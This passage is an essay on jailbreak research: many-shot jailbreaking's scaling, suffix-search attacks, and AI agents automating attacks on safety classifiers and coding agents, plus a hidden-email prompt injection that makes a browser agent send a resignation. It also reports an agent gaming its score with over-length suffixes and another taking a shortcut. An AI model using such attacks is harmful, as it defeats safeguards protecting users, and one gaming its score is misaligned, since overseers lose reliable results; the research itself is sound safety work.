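$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

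examples. With $\lambda$ at one in a million, $\Delta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 20 examples. Solving for the gap gives $\epsilon = 2e^{-\Delta k}/\lambda$, so each extra example shrinks it by the same factor. Under a power law, by contrast, each further example brings a smaller proportional reduction. The theory therefore predicted that adding examples would work, but not the curve that Anthropic measured.

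Wei, Wang and colleagues anticipated part of the later work on defences. Placing two example refusals before the attack cut its success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 1% when the attack used one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it used ten. They mentioned that the refusals could also be placed after the conversation, the position that Chen and colleagues found far more effective in 2026.

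### Longer windows and a different measurement

Two things separated this attack from the 2024 finding. One was the length of prompt that models could accept. Llama 2 couldn't fit 15 examples, and the other open models in the table's tests couldn't fit 20. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with one another, had all begun to offer larger context windows for commercial reasons. Anil and colleagues call their attack "newly feasible" because of these larger windows.

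The other was the decision to measure the probability of a harmful answer at many prompt lengths, which showed that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law. Longer context windows alone didn't lead researchers to do this. Anil and colleagues cite four papers that moved from a few examples to many on other tasks, two of them written at about the same time as theirs, and point out that none describes the form of the curve. They also cite a 2023 paper that had found a power law in how prediction errors on ordinary text fall as the preceding text gets longer. The idea of looking for such a law therefore already existed, but nobody had applied it to jailbreaks.

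Anthropic was well placed to measure how the effectiveness of many-shot jailbreaking changes with model size and safety training. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, was the first author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models. The company also had models of several sizes from one family and snapshots from their training, which outsiders lacked. Anyone with access to a long-context model could have discovered the attack, but few could have made these measurements.

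Both discoveries therefore depended on modest new ideas and on products developers had recently built. This supports the view that jailbreaks are systematic, because new capabilities created openings for attack and researchers soon found them with existing methods. The support is limited, though, because both cases are famous successes and the steps to a discovery usually look obvious in hindsight.

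### An agent that redesigns the search

If the suffix attack came mainly from recombining known parts, a machine might be able to continue the work. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), first published in March 2026, tested this with AI coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received 33 existing attack methods, their results and a program for scoring new ones. It then repeated a loop:

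1. Read the code and results of earlier methods.
2. Write a new search method.
3. Run it with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Use the result to plan the next attempt.

The score was essentially GCG's loss. The agent wrote the search program, and the program found the suffixes.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given safety policy. The suffix had to make it skip its reasoning and classify a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 19 of the 40 (47.5%), while the best methods from two independent runs succeeded on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%). The researchers report only the most successful of about 100 versions from each run, which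 slightly inflates the results, but the gap is large.

In a second experiment, the agent developed methods for making three small models output random strings of ten tokens, without ever working on the eventual target. The researchers then tried the best methods on that target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best agent-designed methods made it output a chosen word in all 50 tests. The best existing method reached 82%, even after its settings had been tuned automatically. The agent's methods carried over to the new model, but each search still needed the target's weights.

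Most of the agent's changes were familiar. It combined parts of published methods, such as one method's way of smoothing gradients over several steps and another's way of scoring replacement tokens. Most of its versions only adjusted settings. When progress stalled, it added ways to get the search unstuck, such as replacing a few tokens at random and searching again.

The paper's abstract calls the results "novel algorithms", but its discussion says that the researchers "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". They say the few new ideas were in the methods for escaping dead ends. One of these methods, iterated local search, is itself a general technique that the paper traces to a 2003 handbook chapter.

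The researchers also tested how much the agents relied on earlier human work by starting some runs with only GCG and internet access. On the random strings, Claude's best loss in these runs was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Claude recovered part of the missing knowledge by finding a published method online.

Panfilov and colleagues also report other limits. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and trying many random seeds. This lowered the loss on the training request but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5 placed the target string in the input at the start, a shortcut that people had to rule out. The researchers suspect that their setup also held back new ideas, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test anything. They therefore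 regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

A similar result holds for jailbreaks in plain language. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, gave a coding agent a program with nine known techniques and had the agent attack GPT-4.1 over 30 rounds. In the later rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. They say the agent "invented" eight ways of building prompts, but each combines two or more of the original techniques.

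### Improving an attack and noticing a weakness

People gave these agents a goal, a score and a collection of attacks, and with those an agent can now improve a known attack. Noticing or explaining a new kind of weakness seems to require more. Nobody had asked Anthropic's researchers to minimise a particular number when they decided to plot log-probabilities against prompt length. An agent rewarded only for successful attacks would have had little reason to make that plot, because the success rate is near zero for shorter prompts.

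The strongest objection is that if an agent's recombination of earlier ideas doesn't count as discovery, much of the human work shouldn't either. GCG is a small change to AutoPrompt, and many-shot jailbreaking extends an attack that others had already tried with up to 20 examples.

There is also direct evidence that agents can work on explanations. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which ran on three Chinese models. Before designing each attack, the attacking agent had to state why it should work, what condition it depended on, and what observation would disprove the explanation. An explanation entered the final collection only after it had been confirmed at least three times.

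The result was 117 explanations in eight families. With one attempt per new task, attacks based on them succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Part of that lead may reflect the attacking agents' stronger models, since the lead shrank or vanished in a smaller comparison where all methods used the same model. But the explanations also contributed, since success fell by 13 points on average when the agent no longer had to say what would refute its hypothesis.

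The researchers also used the explanations to design defences, with a repair for the condition behind each family of attacks, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. On one benchmark, the repairs together cut the attacks' success rate from about 76% to 35%. The attacks stayed the same after the repairs, so an attacker who adapted to them might succeed more often.

This is good evidence that improving attacks and explaining them can't be firmly separated. Still, most of the weaknesses are familiar. The largest group is false claims of authorisation, which the criminals in the Talos logs relied on. Others include fictional framing and splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. The explanations also cover only behaviour. For example, one is that an agent accepts a claim of ownership when nothing else checks permission, but this doesn't explain why its training left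 it that way. Another AI agent judged whether each explanation had held up.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that its internal automated testing had uncovered "a new class of prompt-injection attacks" on the agent in its Atlas browser. According to Tech Digest, the company said the system had found strategies that human-led testing and outside researchers had missed. In one demonstration, instructions hidden in an email made the agent send a resignation message when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Hiding instructions in an email is a well-known attack, so the new class seems to be a variety of a known weakness.

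Automation has also reduced the effort a discovery takes. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes Anvil, a system Anthropic built on Claude to find gaps in its own safeguards. Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity settings and tied with them in the other. In a test of information security, it needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts had needed about 102,200. These figures measure speed and severity, but a system that searches hundreds of times more efficiently may also find kinds of weakness that people would never have had time to find.

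The best evidence that AI can find something new comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude had earlier found mistakes in implementations of such algorithms, but the new attacks exploit flaws in the mathematics. Neither result affects systems in use.

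Researchers have already defined what counts as a break in cryptography, whereas part of the work on jailbreaking in 2023 and 2024 was deciding what to look for. The distinction between improving and noticing therefore describes fairly well what agents have done with jailbreaks so far, but it poorly predicts what they will be unable to do. A fairer test would give an agent a set of models and ask what changes as prompts get longer, without suggesting an attack or a score. The agent's own model would have to predate the many-shot paper, because otherwise its training data might include the answer.
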